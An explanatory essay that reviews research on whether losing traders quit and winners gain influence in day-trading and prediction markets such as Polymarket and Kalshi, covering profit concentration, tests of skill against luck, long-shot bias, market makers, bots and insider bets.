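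Seru and colleagues add that earlier research greatly overestimated how fast investors improve because it ignored those who quit. Suppose a market starts with equal numbers of traders who win 55% and 45% of their bets. Their average win rate is 50%. If all the weaker traders quit, the average rises to 55%, although nobody has improved.

The most detailed evidence comes from day traders, who buy and sell the same share on the same day. Barber and colleagues had complete records from the Taiwan Stock Exchange for 1992 to 2006. About 140,000 people, almost 1% of Taiwan's adults, day traded there in an average month.

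Of the people who had day traded on at least ten days, 44% were still day trading a year later, 24% after two years and 15% after three. The researchers counted people as having quit if they made no day trades for 12 months.

Heavy losses made traders more likely to quit. Compared with traders who had earned up to 0.05% a day after costs, those who had lost 0.85% to 0.90% a day were 72% more likely to quit in a given period. Those who had lost 0.25% to 0.30% a day, a smaller loss that is harder to tell from bad luck, were only 6% more likely to quit.

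Traders who had lost money overall also stopped at surprisingly similar rates to those who had made money. The table shows the share of each group who stopped in an average month, for at least a month or for at least a year.

| Past day trading | Result so far | Stopped for a month or more | Stopped for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 days | Profit | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| 10–49 days | Loss | 43.2% | 6.6% |
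| 400 days or more | Profit | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| 400 days or more | Loss | 9.3% | 2.1% |

A difference this small does little to separate profitable traders from unprofitable ones. If half of a group of newer traders were profitable, and the group quit at the rates in the last column for 12 months, about 54% of those remaining would be profitable, assuming nobody's overall result changed sign. Nearly half the profitable traders would have quit.

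Continuing to trade at a loss is hard to defend as a slow but reasonable way of learning, because past results were a good guide to future ones. People who had made money and had day traded on more than 40 days in the past year went on to earn enough to cover their costs. Traders who had lost money and had more than 80 days' experience made money as a group on only 920 of the next 3,728 trading days. Only about 9% of people who had day traded on 400 days or more had made an overall profit.

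The published version (2020) reports that traders with a history of losses produced 74% of day-trading volume, and that 97% of day traders were likely to lose money in future. As a group, day traders lost money after costs in each of the 15 years. They lost an average of 0.07% of the amount traded per day before costs and 0.24% after costs. At the after-cost rate, someone who traded the same amount on each of 100 days would lose about 24% of that amount.

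Barber and colleagues conclude that rational learning cannot explain most of this trading. Rational newcomers with no special reason to expect success would not have started, and rational traders with a long record of losses would have stopped. The results fit traders who were overconfident from the beginning, learned too slowly from losses, or enjoyed trading enough to accept losing money, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

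*Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2019) followed everyone who began day trading in Brazil's equity futures market between 2013 and 2015. LeCompte, in *Day Trading a Bust?*, puts the number at 19,646. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97% lost money. According to a 2020 version of *Day Trading for a Living?*, only 0.4% of this group earned more than a bank teller ($54 a day), and the most successful person averaged $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560.

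Finance Magnates reports that about 30% of those who traded for only one day made a profit, compared with 3% of those who lasted more than 300 days. This gap could arise even if experience made no one worse, because bad traders are less likely to be ahead by luck after many bets. A bettor who always wins 45% of even-money bets has a 45% chance of being ahead after one bet but only about a 4% chance after 300. Still, 97% of the traders who lasted more than 300 days had kept trading without making an overall profit, despite hundreds of days of feedback.

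A later study suggests that Brazilian day traders used the wrong measures to decide when to quit. *Why Do Individuals Keep Trading and Losing?* (2023) covered 39,744 people who had day traded on at least 30 days before they quit. According to LeCompte's summary, quitting was linked to whether the last day had ended in a profit and how often the trader had won in the past, but not to the size of their losses or whether they had made money overall. Someone who makes $10 on four days out of five and loses $60 on the fifth has a high win rate but loses an average of $4 a day.

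These studies cover shares and futures, where traders do not bet on a stated event. Spread trading in Britain is a little closer to betting. Customers stake a sum on each point that a share index moves. At £50 a point, a customer who bets on a rise makes £1,000 if the index rises 20 points and loses £1,000 if it falls 20. Most positions last less than a day, so customers get feedback quickly.

Ma, Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues, in *Are the least successful traders those most likely to exit the market?*, studied 5,164 customers of one such firm between 2006 and 2012. The least profitable customers tended to stop sooner than average, as the theory predicts, but so did the most profitable ones. Those who had roughly broken even were the most likely to stay. The researchers found similar results at two other firms, one in Britain and one in South Africa.

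Ma and colleagues suggest that some winners leave to protect their profits or to avoid regretting a later loss. In Taiwan, too, day traders who had earned more than 0.30% a day after costs were more likely to quit than those who had made or lost a little. If successful forecasters in prediction markets behave the same way, they would take some of the best opinions out of the market, just as losing forecasters take out some of the worst.

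None of these samples includes traders on Polymarket or Kalshi, so they cannot show how often early losers leave those markets. Event contracts might make quitting easier, because each one ends in a clear win or loss and traders can compare their results with the probabilities implied by the prices. But a Taiwanese day trader could collect a hundred daily results within a year, more feedback than someone who bets only on elections will get in a lifetime.

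### Why losing traders stay

Barber and colleagues describe a 2001 model by Gervais and Odean in which traders attribute their wins to skill and their losses to bad luck. As a result, successful traders become overconfident, and unsuccessful ones are slow to realise how little ability they have.

A small bias of this kind can be expensive. Suppose the bad trader from the earlier example counts each loss as only nine-tenths of a loss. Out of every 100 bets they win 45 and lose 55, but they count the losses as 49.5, so their excess of losses over wins seems to grow by 4.5 instead of 10. They take about 244 bets to reach the limit of 11, and at 2% stakes they lose 49% of their starting bankroll instead of 22%. If they count each loss as less than about 82% of a loss, they will on average become more confident as they lose money.

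In research from the University of Iowa, individual investors who made a good return on their first purchase became more aggressive in later ones, and their earnings fell with each purchase. Yiming Qian, one of the researchers, told Newswise that institutional investors' earnings did not change in this way (*University of Iowa Study Suggests Experience Does Not Help Novice Investors*).

Traders can also hide losses from themselves by not selling. Many investors sell holdings that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, a habit that economists call the disposition effect. In experiments reported in *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Jin and Odean, 2021), investors judged their ability by the gains and losses they had realised rather than by their whole portfolio's performance.

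Suppose a trader buys 100 contracts on each of two events at $0.50. One contract rises to $0.60 and the other falls to $0.30. If the trader sells the first and keeps the second, their completed trades show a $10 profit, although they are $10 down overall. They will have to recognise any loss on the second contract when its event resolves, but if that is a year away, they may make many more bets before then.

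Some traders bet more after losing. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that people become more willing to take risks after losses. The simplest way to chase losses is to double the stake after each one. A trader who starts at 2% of their bankroll and loses five bets in a row will stake 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% of that starting bankroll, a total of 62%. Someone who wins 45% of the time will take about 42 bets, on average, to first lose five in a row.

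Until then, each win recovers all the losses since the previous win and adds a small profit. The trader's bankroll may therefore grow, giving them no obvious reason to stop, even though they lose more bets than they win.

Overconfidence at the start acts much like slow learning. A newcomer who starts out 9-to-1 confident of being good needs 22 more losses than wins to become 9-to-1 confident of being bad. At 2% stakes, this costs 44% of the bankroll. In Taiwan, more people took up day trading after the market had risen and after weeks in which existing day traders had done well. Barber and colleagues suggest that people hear more about successful traders than unsuccessful ones, so newcomers may overestimate their chances.

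Other people keep trading because they hope to win a prize or enjoy it. Blanchard and Bernard (2011), in *The performance of amateur traders on a public internet site*, studied a French trading contest in which people risked their own money and could win up to €10,000 a month. Over 29 months, more than 99% of the traders lost money before prizes, and the average portfolio fell from 100 to 7. Even with prizes included, 95% lost money. Yet 586 of the 688 traders who had taken part were still active at the end. A large prize makes risky bets more attractive, so the traders who stayed had not necessarily failed to notice their losses.

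Barber and colleagues also cite evidence that some people treat trading as gambling. When Taiwan introduced a national lottery, trading on its stock exchange fell by about a quarter. People who trade for fun may know they are losing and decide the entertainment is worth the money. If so, better information about their skill would not make them leave.

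## Who wins and who loses on Polymarket

Losing day traders often carry on for years. Polymarket's public records let researchers check whether its market sorts traders any better.

If prediction markets sort forecasters by skill, accounts that profit on one set of events should tend to profit on the next. Losing accounts should leave or bet less, winning accounts should bet more, and over the years a growing share of the money should belong to accounts with good records. To test this, researchers have to follow accounts over time, because a ranking by total profit would look much the same whether the winners were skilled or lucky.

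### How the gains and losses are spread

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, added up the results of 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. About 69% of users lost money. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. The data cover about 2.48 million accounts, so that top group would be roughly 7,700 accounts, or one in 320.

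These figures have changed between versions. Edelstein (2026), in *Study: You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket*, reported on an earlier draft that used 70 million trades and found that 70.8% of users had lost money and the top 1% had taken 84% of the gains. In August 2026, three of the four researchers wrote in Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026) that about 40% of users were in profit.

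Different measures of profit may explain part of the gap. *Polymarket Users*, a public dataset by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, provides five versions of each user's total profit. The main one adds the user's cash to the current market value of their open contracts, so a user can show a profit on a bet that later fails. Another counts only events that have resolved.

Most users bet small amounts. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. The median user made 46 trades on 10 days, and the average trade was worth $6.50. About 56% of accounts lost money, but 58% finished within $100 of where they started. The typical user spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2.

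A trader can learn very little from results like these. On 46 independent even-money bets of $6.50, luck typically shifts the total by about $44. A poor forecaster who wins 47.5% of such bets would lose $15 on average, much less than the typical effect of luck. At the same pace, a user would need about a year to make the 400 bets in the earlier test of a 55% win rate, and longer if several trades were on the same event. Users who mostly traded politics made just 13 trades in the six weeks.

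About 11% of the accounts made at least 1,000 trades, and they traded on 39 of the 42 days on average. The typical account in this group lost about $140. A third lost more than $1,000, while 27% gained more than $1,000. Heavy losses had not yet driven these traders away, although six weeks is a short time.

The researchers chose accounts from the latest trades on ten busy events, so frequent traders were more likely to be included than occasional ones. About 29% of the initial 16,836 accounts showed no activity in the following six weeks. Their owners may have quit, taken a break or moved to another account.

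### Why concentrated profits prove little

Profits can be just as concentrated in a market where nobody has any skill. If 1,000 people each make 100 fair even-money bets, with ten of them staking $2,000 a time and the other 990 staking $5, the ten account for 80% of the money staked. About half of each group will finish ahead. The five or so winners among the big bettors make about $16,000 each and the 495 or so among the small bettors make about $40 each, so 1% of the winners take about 80% of the profits.

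According to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers more than 3.1 million Polymarket accounts, the top 1% account for 79.2% of the money traded. These accounts did not necessarily make the most profit. But with stakes this unequal, a small group would take most of the winnings even if every outcome were a coin toss.

The large share of losing accounts is also weaker evidence of differences in forecasting skill than it looks. If 100 people each buy one share of the same correctly priced contract at $0.30 from one seller, there is a 70% chance that all 100 lose their money to the seller. That would leave 100 losing accounts and one winning account, though nobody forecast better than anyone else.

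The accounts with the most money are not reliably the best forecasters either. Quantpedia's *How Wise is the Crowd in Prediction Markets* presents research in which the best-funded traders, known as whales, lost money on average to people who placed small orders. The researchers suspect that many whales bet out of ideological conviction and overpay. If the market had already sorted its traders well, the largest accounts should win on average. Some clearly do win, since the biggest profits require large stakes, but Investments & Wealth Review reports that the biggest winners and losers trade in much the same way.

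Akey and colleagues "urge caution" about reading skill into their results because they lack the usual tools for judging performance in financial markets. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* quotes the passage.

### Whether winners keep winning

Persistence is a better test of skill than the size of the profits, because luck in one month doesn't carry over to the next. Akey and colleagues found that users' monthly results were modestly persistent, but they add that this may be due to which users remain in the sample rather than to skill.

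To see how that could happen, suppose 200 traders each have an even chance of winning in any month. Half are cautious and win or lose $10 a month. The other half are reckless, win or lose $1,000 a month, and quit after their first loss. A researcher who studies only the accounts still active after two months will find all 100 cautious traders but only about 25 of the reckless ones, all of whom won both months.

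Of the 75 remaining accounts that won in the first month, 50 (67%) won again in the second. Of the 50 that lost in the first month, 25 (50%) won in the second. This difference comes entirely from the absence of the 75 reckless traders, although it makes the winners appear skilled.

Selection can also hide real differences in skill. If the worst forecasters quit after one bad month, researchers can't observe a second, so losses look less persistent than they would have been had those forecasters stayed. Modest persistence in monthly profits is therefore consistent with almost no skill or with quite a lot of it. Researchers need a way to compare each account's record with what luck alone would produce.

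### A comparison with coin flips

Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026) built such a test in *Prediction Market Accuracy*, a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.8 billion in trading. According to LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?*, they used contracts created from the start of 2023 and resolved by the end of 2025, and included only accounts with at least ten trades.

The test compares a trader's actual profit with the profits from 10,000 simulations of the same bets, with a coin flip deciding the side of each bet. If the actual profit is higher than in nearly all the simulations, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the researchers class the trader as skilled.

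Two invented accounts show how this differs from ranking people by profit. The first trader bets $10,000 once at even money and wins $10,000. The second makes 1,000 separate even-money bets of $10 and wins 550 of them, for a profit of $1,000. The first trader made ten times as much, but about 5,000 of the 10,000 random versions of that account would do at least as well, compared with only about nine for the second trader.

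By this standard, 3.14% of accounts were skilled, or about 54,000 if the percentage applies to all 1.72 million. Another 0.1% were market makers, who make money by posting offers. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that 67% of accounts had lost money, close to the 69% that Akey and colleagues found. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts beat the coin flips.

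Together, the skilled traders and market makers took just over 30% of all profits. Most of the winnings therefore went to people whose results the researchers could not tell apart from luck. Some of them may well be good forecasters, because someone who makes a few large, well-judged bets on elections could not pass the test for skill for many years.

A share of 3.14% would mean little on its own, because some traders would pass by luck. If the cutoff were the best 2.5% of the random versions, for example, 43,000 of the 1.72 million accounts would pass even if no trader had any skill. The better evidence is that 44% of the traders first classed as skilled passed again when tested on other events. If they had passed the first time by luck alone, only about 2.5% would have passed again under that cutoff.

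Some of the 56% who failed the second time were skilled. Skilled traders can easily fail a repeat test if they have not made enough bets.

The winners who did not beat the coin flips did much worse later, and about 60% of them went on to lose money, according to ForkLog. That is only slightly below the 67% of all accounts that lost, so these traders' earlier profits were a poor predictor of their later results.

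The 44% should be treated with caution because traders make related bets and buy the same contract repeatedly. A trader who backs one party in many states might pass the test on two separate groups of states because of the same polling error. If a trader buys the same contract 200 times, a single coin flip should decide all 200 purchases. With a separate flip for each purchase, the random versions would mostly come out near zero, so one lucky outcome would look like overwhelming proof of skill.

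Still, luck is very unlikely to explain a figure as high as 44%, which is the best evidence so far that some Polymarket traders have a lasting advantage. That advantage may not come from forecasting, since fast software or inside information would also beat a coin flip.

The skilled accounts also appear to have most of the influence on prices. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts cause most of the movement of prices toward the right value. Their trades predict later prices and final outcomes, and they react as soon as news arrives. The other accounts generate most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate, and the skilled minority profits from their losses.

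This fits the idea that money gives good forecasters more say, but it doesn't show that they gained that say through past winnings. Someone who arrives on Polymarket with $100,000 and a good source of news can correct a price on their first day. To show sorting, researchers would need to find that skilled traders' share of the money grew because they won it from others.

### Long shots and experience

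If losing traders learn or leave, those who have traded longest should no longer make simple mistakes. Buying long shots may be one such mistake, since bettors in many other markets have tended to overpay for them. According to BeInCrypto, the bottom 95% of Polymarket users make 56% of their trades at prices below $0.10 or above $0.90, compared with 28% for the top 0.1% of earners.

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used the dataset that Akey and colleagues released to calculate what each of these purchases would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until resolution. Contracts bought below $0.10 lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while those bought at $0.90 or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar.

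The size of the long-shot loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47 cents per dollar to a gain of 8 cents, because a few big events strongly affect the total. If every contract counts equally, regardless of spending, the loss is 6.3 cents. If related contracts are combined into one event and every event counts equally, long shots gain 4.1 cents. The losses are clearest in politics and cryptocurrency, and sports shows no such pattern.

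Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured each account's experience by how much it had spent in the previous six months, how many of those months it had traded in, how many markets it had traded in, and how long ago it had made its first trade. They then divided the accounts into five equal groups.

| Experience | Return on long shots | Return on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Least | −38.3% | +0.60% |
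| Second group | −44.1% | +0.66% |
| Third group | −23.7% | +0.54% |
| Fourth group | −22.3% | +0.65% |
| Most | −21.6% | +0.84% |

All five groups lost money on long shots, and none of their confidence intervals includes zero. Every group also did worse than the overall figure of −19.3%, so the groups must leave out some purchases, probably those of newcomers with no record to rank.

More experienced accounts lost less per dollar, which could mean that people learn or that the worst buyers of long shots gave up, as many of the weaker Finnish investors did. This table cannot separate the two explanations, because each row contains different people. Telling them apart would require comparing the early trades of today's experienced accounts with those of accounts that left. If the survivors were already better at the start, the improvement came from selection.

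In a narrower comparison, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe matched purchases of the same contract made in the same week and within the same one-cent price range. The most experienced accounts did only 0.83 percentage points better than the average matched purchase. Most of their advantage over beginners therefore came from which long shots they bought and when. They may have used good judgment, or they may have favoured kinds of events where long shots happened to pay better.

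The most experienced group also lost the most money in total. It bought so many long shots that it accounted for 58.2% of the gross losses on them, counting only purchases with no recorded resale.

Traders learn very little from their results on long shots about whether they overpaid. The average price of these purchases was 1.17 cents, and the contracts paid out about 0.94% of the time. A typical user made 46 trades. If all 46 had been on such contracts in unrelated events, the chance of losing every one would have been 65%, compared with 58% if the contracts had been priced correctly.

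Prices before resolution can be misleading. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed a set of long shots that people had bought by posting an offer and waiting. A day later, the contracts were trading on average 6.6% above what the buyers had paid, but by resolution the same purchases had lost 36%. The buyers might not have been able to sell at the higher price.

Some accounts have a lasting taste for long shots. The researchers identified the tenth of accounts that bought the most long shots, after adjusting for how much and what they usually traded. Six months later, 30% of those that could still be classified were in the top tenth again, three times the rate expected by chance. But they lost only slightly more than other accounts the following month, 22.0 cents per dollar against 20.3. Other accounts also make about three-quarters of the long-shot purchases, so most of the losses would remain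 if these enthusiasts were driven out.

These results count against the strongest version of the sorting idea, in which surviving traders have learned to avoid bad bets. They are weaker evidence about who wins overall, because long shots made up only 1.2% of the money spent. An experienced trader can lose a fifth of the money they put into long shots and still have a profitable account.

### One person with several accounts

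All these studies count accounts, which Polymarket calls wallets, and one person can own several. The number of "traders" also depends on which records one counts. Envio, a blockchain data company, lists 7.36 million wallet records for Polymarket but only 2.68 million accounts that have ever held a position.

A trader who splits money between wallets can appear in the records as both a winner and a loser. Someone who spends $1,000 on "yes" at $0.50 from one wallet and $1,000 on "no" at the same price from another breaks even whatever the outcome, but the records show one account that made $1,000 and another that lost $1,000.

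The effect on exit and persistence may be more serious. A trader who loses $500, abandons the wallet and starts again with a new one looks like a loser who quit and a newcomer who replaced them, so the market appears to have removed a bad forecaster who is still betting. A successful trader who changes wallets to stop others from copying them looks like a winner who left, and their record starts again from zero. One who splits their bets across ten wallets makes profits look less concentrated than they are, and each wallet has fewer bets with which to pass a test of skill.

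Researchers can correct for only part of this. Allium, another data company, publishes a table of profits that merges wallets recorded on the blockchain as having the same owner. If the blockchain records no owner, the table treats each wallet as a separate person, so someone with several such wallets is still counted several times.

Some wallets may not belong to real bettors. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for it by flagging accounts that did much of their trading with a few others. They flagged 17.7% of accounts, but these accounted for only 3.9% of the money buyers spent. Akey and colleagues detect suspicious accounts in a similar way but keep them in their main profit figures.

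These accounts are numerous and small, so they affect percentages of users much more than percentages of money. If 69% of all accounts lost money, removing the 17.7% could leave a share of losers anywhere from 62%, if every removed account had lost, to 84%, if none had. The share of profits going to the largest winners would probably change much less.

### Whether winners raise their stakes

Growing stakes are half of the sorting mechanism, but there appears to be no published study of whether Polymarket traders bet more after they win. A few accounts trade most of the money, but that doesn't show that their stakes grew, because their owners may have been rich when they arrived.

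Polymarket's public records could at least partly show whether traders stake more after winning. A researcher could take accounts with similar histories and compare how much recent winners and recent losers staked over the next month. Winners might stake more because they have more money or because they are more confident. Separating the two effects requires knowing each trader's bankroll, and the records don't show money the trader holds in other wallets or in a bank account.

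If winners raised their stakes, the effect on the market's forecasts would depend on whether those winners were skilled or lucky. Larger bets from the 44% of skilled traders who passed the test twice would mostly improve the forecasts. Lucky winners who bet more would have more influence for a while, and then about 60% of them would start to lose.

Winners can also gain influence without betting more themselves when other people copy their trades. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) examines this copy trading on Polymarket. People who choose accounts from a list of the biggest profits will mostly copy accounts that failed to beat a coin flip.

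## Whether profits reward forecasting or trading technique

The Polymarket traders who beat the coin flips may have bought more cheaply, reacted to news faster or known the result in advance. If such advantages explain most profits, money flows to traders who may be no better than anyone else at forecasting the next event.

### Right more often, but losing money

A February 2026 paper by Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego analyzed 222 million Polymarket trades. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, the paper measured separately whether traders picked the winning side and how good a price they got. Retail traders picked the winner 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Among human traders, the ability to pick winners was almost unrelated to the ability to get good prices.

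A trader who always pays $0.85 per contract and is right 84% of the time gets back $0.84 on average, a loss of about 1%. A trader who always pays $0.50 and is right 55% of the time gets back $0.55 on average, a gain of 10%. The first trader wins far more often, but makes only $0.15 on each win and loses $0.85 otherwise.

Many retail traders were in the $0.85 buyer's position because they bought late. On average, casual traders bought about three days before resolution, while bots bought more than eight days before. Quantpedia attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to this timing and the rest to earning the spread and placing orders better.

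Della Vedova identified bots by how much they traded, so a person who traded heavily could count as one. LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution* gives the cutoffs as more than 50 trades a day or 1,000 in total, which 73,935 of about 1.98 million accounts met. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Silverman, Popper and Patino, applies the same definition to accounts active since the start of 2025. Together, these bots made $131 million, mostly through 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000. Most of the bots lost money, so heavy trading is not enough to make a profit.

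### What a hit rate leaves out

A trader's hit rate, the share of their trades on the winning side, shows forecasting skill only when compared with the prices they paid, because anyone can raise it by buying favourites. The trader who was right 84% of the time at $0.85 won one percentage point less often than the price implied. The one who was right 55% of the time at $0.50 beat the price by five points, so by this measure the trader who made money was also the better forecaster.

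The bots' hit rate of 49.9% is weak evidence of how well they forecast. Suppose a market maker buys 100 "yes" contracts and 100 "no" contracts on the same event, all at $0.49. Half of them will win whatever happens, and the maker will collect $100 for contracts that cost $98.

Della Vedova also compared hit rates with prices and found that no type of trader won more often than prices implied. The retail traders' higher hit rate is therefore not evidence that they forecast better than the bots. The average profit on contracts held to resolution is the hit rate minus the average price paid, so the finding also makes the bots' $133 million harder to explain. The bots may have paid less than the price used in the comparison, bought more contracts when they had a larger edge, or sold some before resolution. Paying less could come from trading technique alone, but buying more when their edge was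 larger would take judgment.

Tests of AI traders also show that a higher hit rate does not always bring better returns. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, let language models trade with real money on Polymarket for a month. One model won 71.4% of its resolved positions and lost 1.85% of its money, while another won only 10.5% of its positions and lost 0.09% of its money. The researchers did not score the models' probabilities, so we cannot tell from these results which model forecast better. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an earlier study in which training an AI agent to pick the right side more often could worsen its returns. The agent with the highest hit rate lost 14.8%.

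### How much of being early is foresight

Della Vedova counts good timing as execution, but traders can't profit from being early unless they also have information that the price doesn't yet reflect. Suppose a contract costs $0.50 eight days before resolution. Five days later, news will move the price to either $0.85 or $0.15, with equal chances, and the price always equals the true probability. A trader who buys "yes" at the start wins half the time, and one who waits for the news and buys whichever side then costs $0.85 wins 85% of the time, but both break even on average.

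To profit by buying early, a trader has to predict the news better than the price does. If they pick the right direction 55% of the time, their $0.50 contract will be worth an average of

0.55 × $0.85 + 0.45 × $0.15 = $0.535

after the news. They earn 3.5 cents per contract by forecasting.

Another way to divide the profit uses the midpoint, the price halfway between the best posted offers to buy and to sell:

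profit = (payout − midpoint) + (midpoint − price paid).

Suppose a maker buys at $0.58 when the midpoint is $0.59, and such contracts pay out 63% of the time. The maker earns an average of five cents per contract, four from forecasting and one from getting a good price. This method counts money made by buying before the price moves as forecasting. If all the bots' timing advantage were counted that way, technique would account for only about 30% of their total advantage.

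The true share is probably higher, since traders can buy early without foresight. A maker who posts offers from a market's first day will have an early average purchase date without predicting any news. Early buyers may also get a discount for tying up their money. A program that reads an announcement two seconds before everyone else makes money from correct information, but the price would have moved two seconds later anyway.

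Della Vedova found that the usual benchmark, a volume-weighted average price, creates a false negative relationship between accuracy and execution and makes skill at getting good prices look only a fifth as persistent as it is. In a separate test on 14.1 million stock-option contracts, accuracy and execution were again nearly independent, but more accurate traders did make more money. Whether traders with higher hit rates lose money therefore seems to depend on the type of market.

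### What makers earn

Akey and colleagues found that successful Polymarket traders post offers, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. According to a summary of the work, about one in five losing traders would have made a profit without the cost of accepting offers, and the rest would still have lost money.

A market maker can earn the spread without foresight when takers know nothing the maker doesn't. Suppose the true probability is 0.59, and a maker offers to buy at $0.58 and sell at $0.60. Each trade with an uninformed taker earns the maker one cent. But if one taker in ten has just seen news that raises the probability to 0.70, that taker buys at $0.60 and costs the maker ten cents. Over ten trades, the maker gains nine cents and loses ten. Makers therefore need to notice when their prices are out of date. This may help explain why Investments & Wealth Review reports that both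 the biggest winners and the biggest losers on Polymarket act as market makers.

Makers also do better than takers on Kalshi. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. The average return was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers. Only takers paid fees during this period.

Both averages are negative because they give a five-cent contract as much weight as a 95-cent one. Suppose "yes" costs $0.05 and wins 3% of the time. The buyer of "yes" loses 40% on average, and the buyer of "no", who pays $0.95, gains about 2%. The average of the two returns is −19%, although one side loses the same amount of money the other gains. Makers who bought contracts at $0.50 or more earned an average of 2.6%.

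Part of the gap between makers and takers comes from what they buy. Takers bought 56.5% of the contracts priced at ten cents or less, which lost more than 60% on average. Bürgi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which takers have more extreme beliefs than makers, so takers would rather accept a poor price than risk missing the trade. If the model is right, some of the makers' advantage comes from better forecasts.

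Makers can also profit by knowing which kinds of contract tend to be overpriced. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that makers earned twice as much per contract in markets about a single company or person as in broader ones. Takers in those markets were better informed, but makers still earned more because traders bought too much "yes" in markets that mostly resolved "no". A maker who sells "yes" at $0.20 on events that happen 15% of the time earns an average of $0.05 per contract. They need no special knowledge of the company, but their forecast of 0.15 is still more accurate than the price.

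Some evidence suggests that the spread matters less than Della Vedova's results imply. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined about a day of trading in Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Regular makers got 91.4% of their profit at resolution and less than 9% by buying and selling beforehand. However, profit received at resolution can still come from the spread. The maker who bought both sides at $0.49 and held them would receive the whole $2 profit at resolution.

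Arbitrageurs profit from inconsistent prices, so they don't need to forecast. If "yes" costs $0.45 and "no" costs $0.52, a trader who buys both pays $0.97 and is certain to receive $1. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors* reports that arbitrageurs made about $40 million on Polymarket in one year.

### Profiting with a worse forecast than the price

Even someone who only places ordinary bets can profit while forecasting less accurately than the market. Gu and colleagues proved this with a formula for traders who buy more contracts the further their forecast is from the price. Let *b* be the trader's forecast, *p* the price and *q* the true probability. If the trader buys 2(*b* − *p*) contracts, in units of any size, and does not move the price, the average profit is

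2(*b* − *p*)(*q* − *p*) = [(*p* − *q*)² − (*b* − *q*)²] + (*b* − *p*)².

The part in square brackets is the trader's accuracy advantage, which is negative if the price is closer to the truth than the trader's forecast. The last term depends only on how much the trader disagrees with the price, and it is never negative. In a real market, the trader also pushes the price up while buying, which reduces the profit.

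The table applies the formula to two forecasters, in units of 100 contracts. The price is $0.50 and the true probability is 0.60.

| Forecast | "Yes" contracts bought | Accuracy advantage | Disagreement | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 24 | +$0.96 | +$1.44 | $2.40 |
| 0.90 | 80 | −$8.00 | +$16.00 | $8.00 |

The forecaster who said 0.90 is much further from the truth than the price is, but earns over three times as much as the one who said 0.62 because they bet more on the right side. They could get rich this way if their stakes were small compared with their bankroll. Under the Kelly rule, however, their overconfidence would lead them to stake 80% of their bankroll each time, and the bankroll would typically shrink by about 25% per bet.

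Accurate forecasters can also find nothing worth buying. Suppose makers offer to buy at $0.58 and sell at $0.62, and a forecaster correctly puts the probability at 0.61. Their forecast is more accurate than the $0.60 midpoint, but they would lose a cent on average by buying at $0.62. They can profit only by posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it.

Gu and colleagues tested the formula on 94,453 forecasts that AI models made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market, but its simulated bets returned 16.8%. Its lower accuracy reduced the return by 15.4 percentage points, and its disagreement with the market price increased it by 32.2. The simulation assumed that the bets did not move prices.

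The researchers also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, and measured both profit and accuracy. The agent finished with $360.67, a return of about 80%. By their calculation, 72 percentage points came from greater accuracy than the market and eight from disagreement. Without the agent's three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24.2%. The result is weak evidence of skill because it covers only about a month and depends so heavily on a few bets.

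*Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecasting test for AI agents, scores the agents' probabilities separately from their profits because profit also depends on which markets an agent chooses, how much it bets and when.

### Money from inside knowledge

Insiders can make a lot of money from a single event by trading on information the public doesn't have. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* describes an American servicemember who made more than $400,000 on Polymarket using classified information about the planned capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and a Google engineer who made more than $1 million using confidential data on search traffic.

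Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* describes six new Polymarket wallets that made about $1.2 million by betting on an American strike on Iran hours before it happened in February 2026. One placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. A winning $10,000 bet at $0.17 pays almost $59,000. The winner can then bet nearly six times as much on a subject they may know nothing about.

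Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined 66,425 bets of at least $2,500 at prices of $0.35 or less. If those prices were accurate, at most 35% of the bets would be expected to win. Overall 14% won, but in markets on the military and defence 52% did. The group notes that unusual success can also occur without inside information, when the public misjudges an event, as it did with Donald Trump's victory in 2024. Many of the winning bets may also have been on the same few events.

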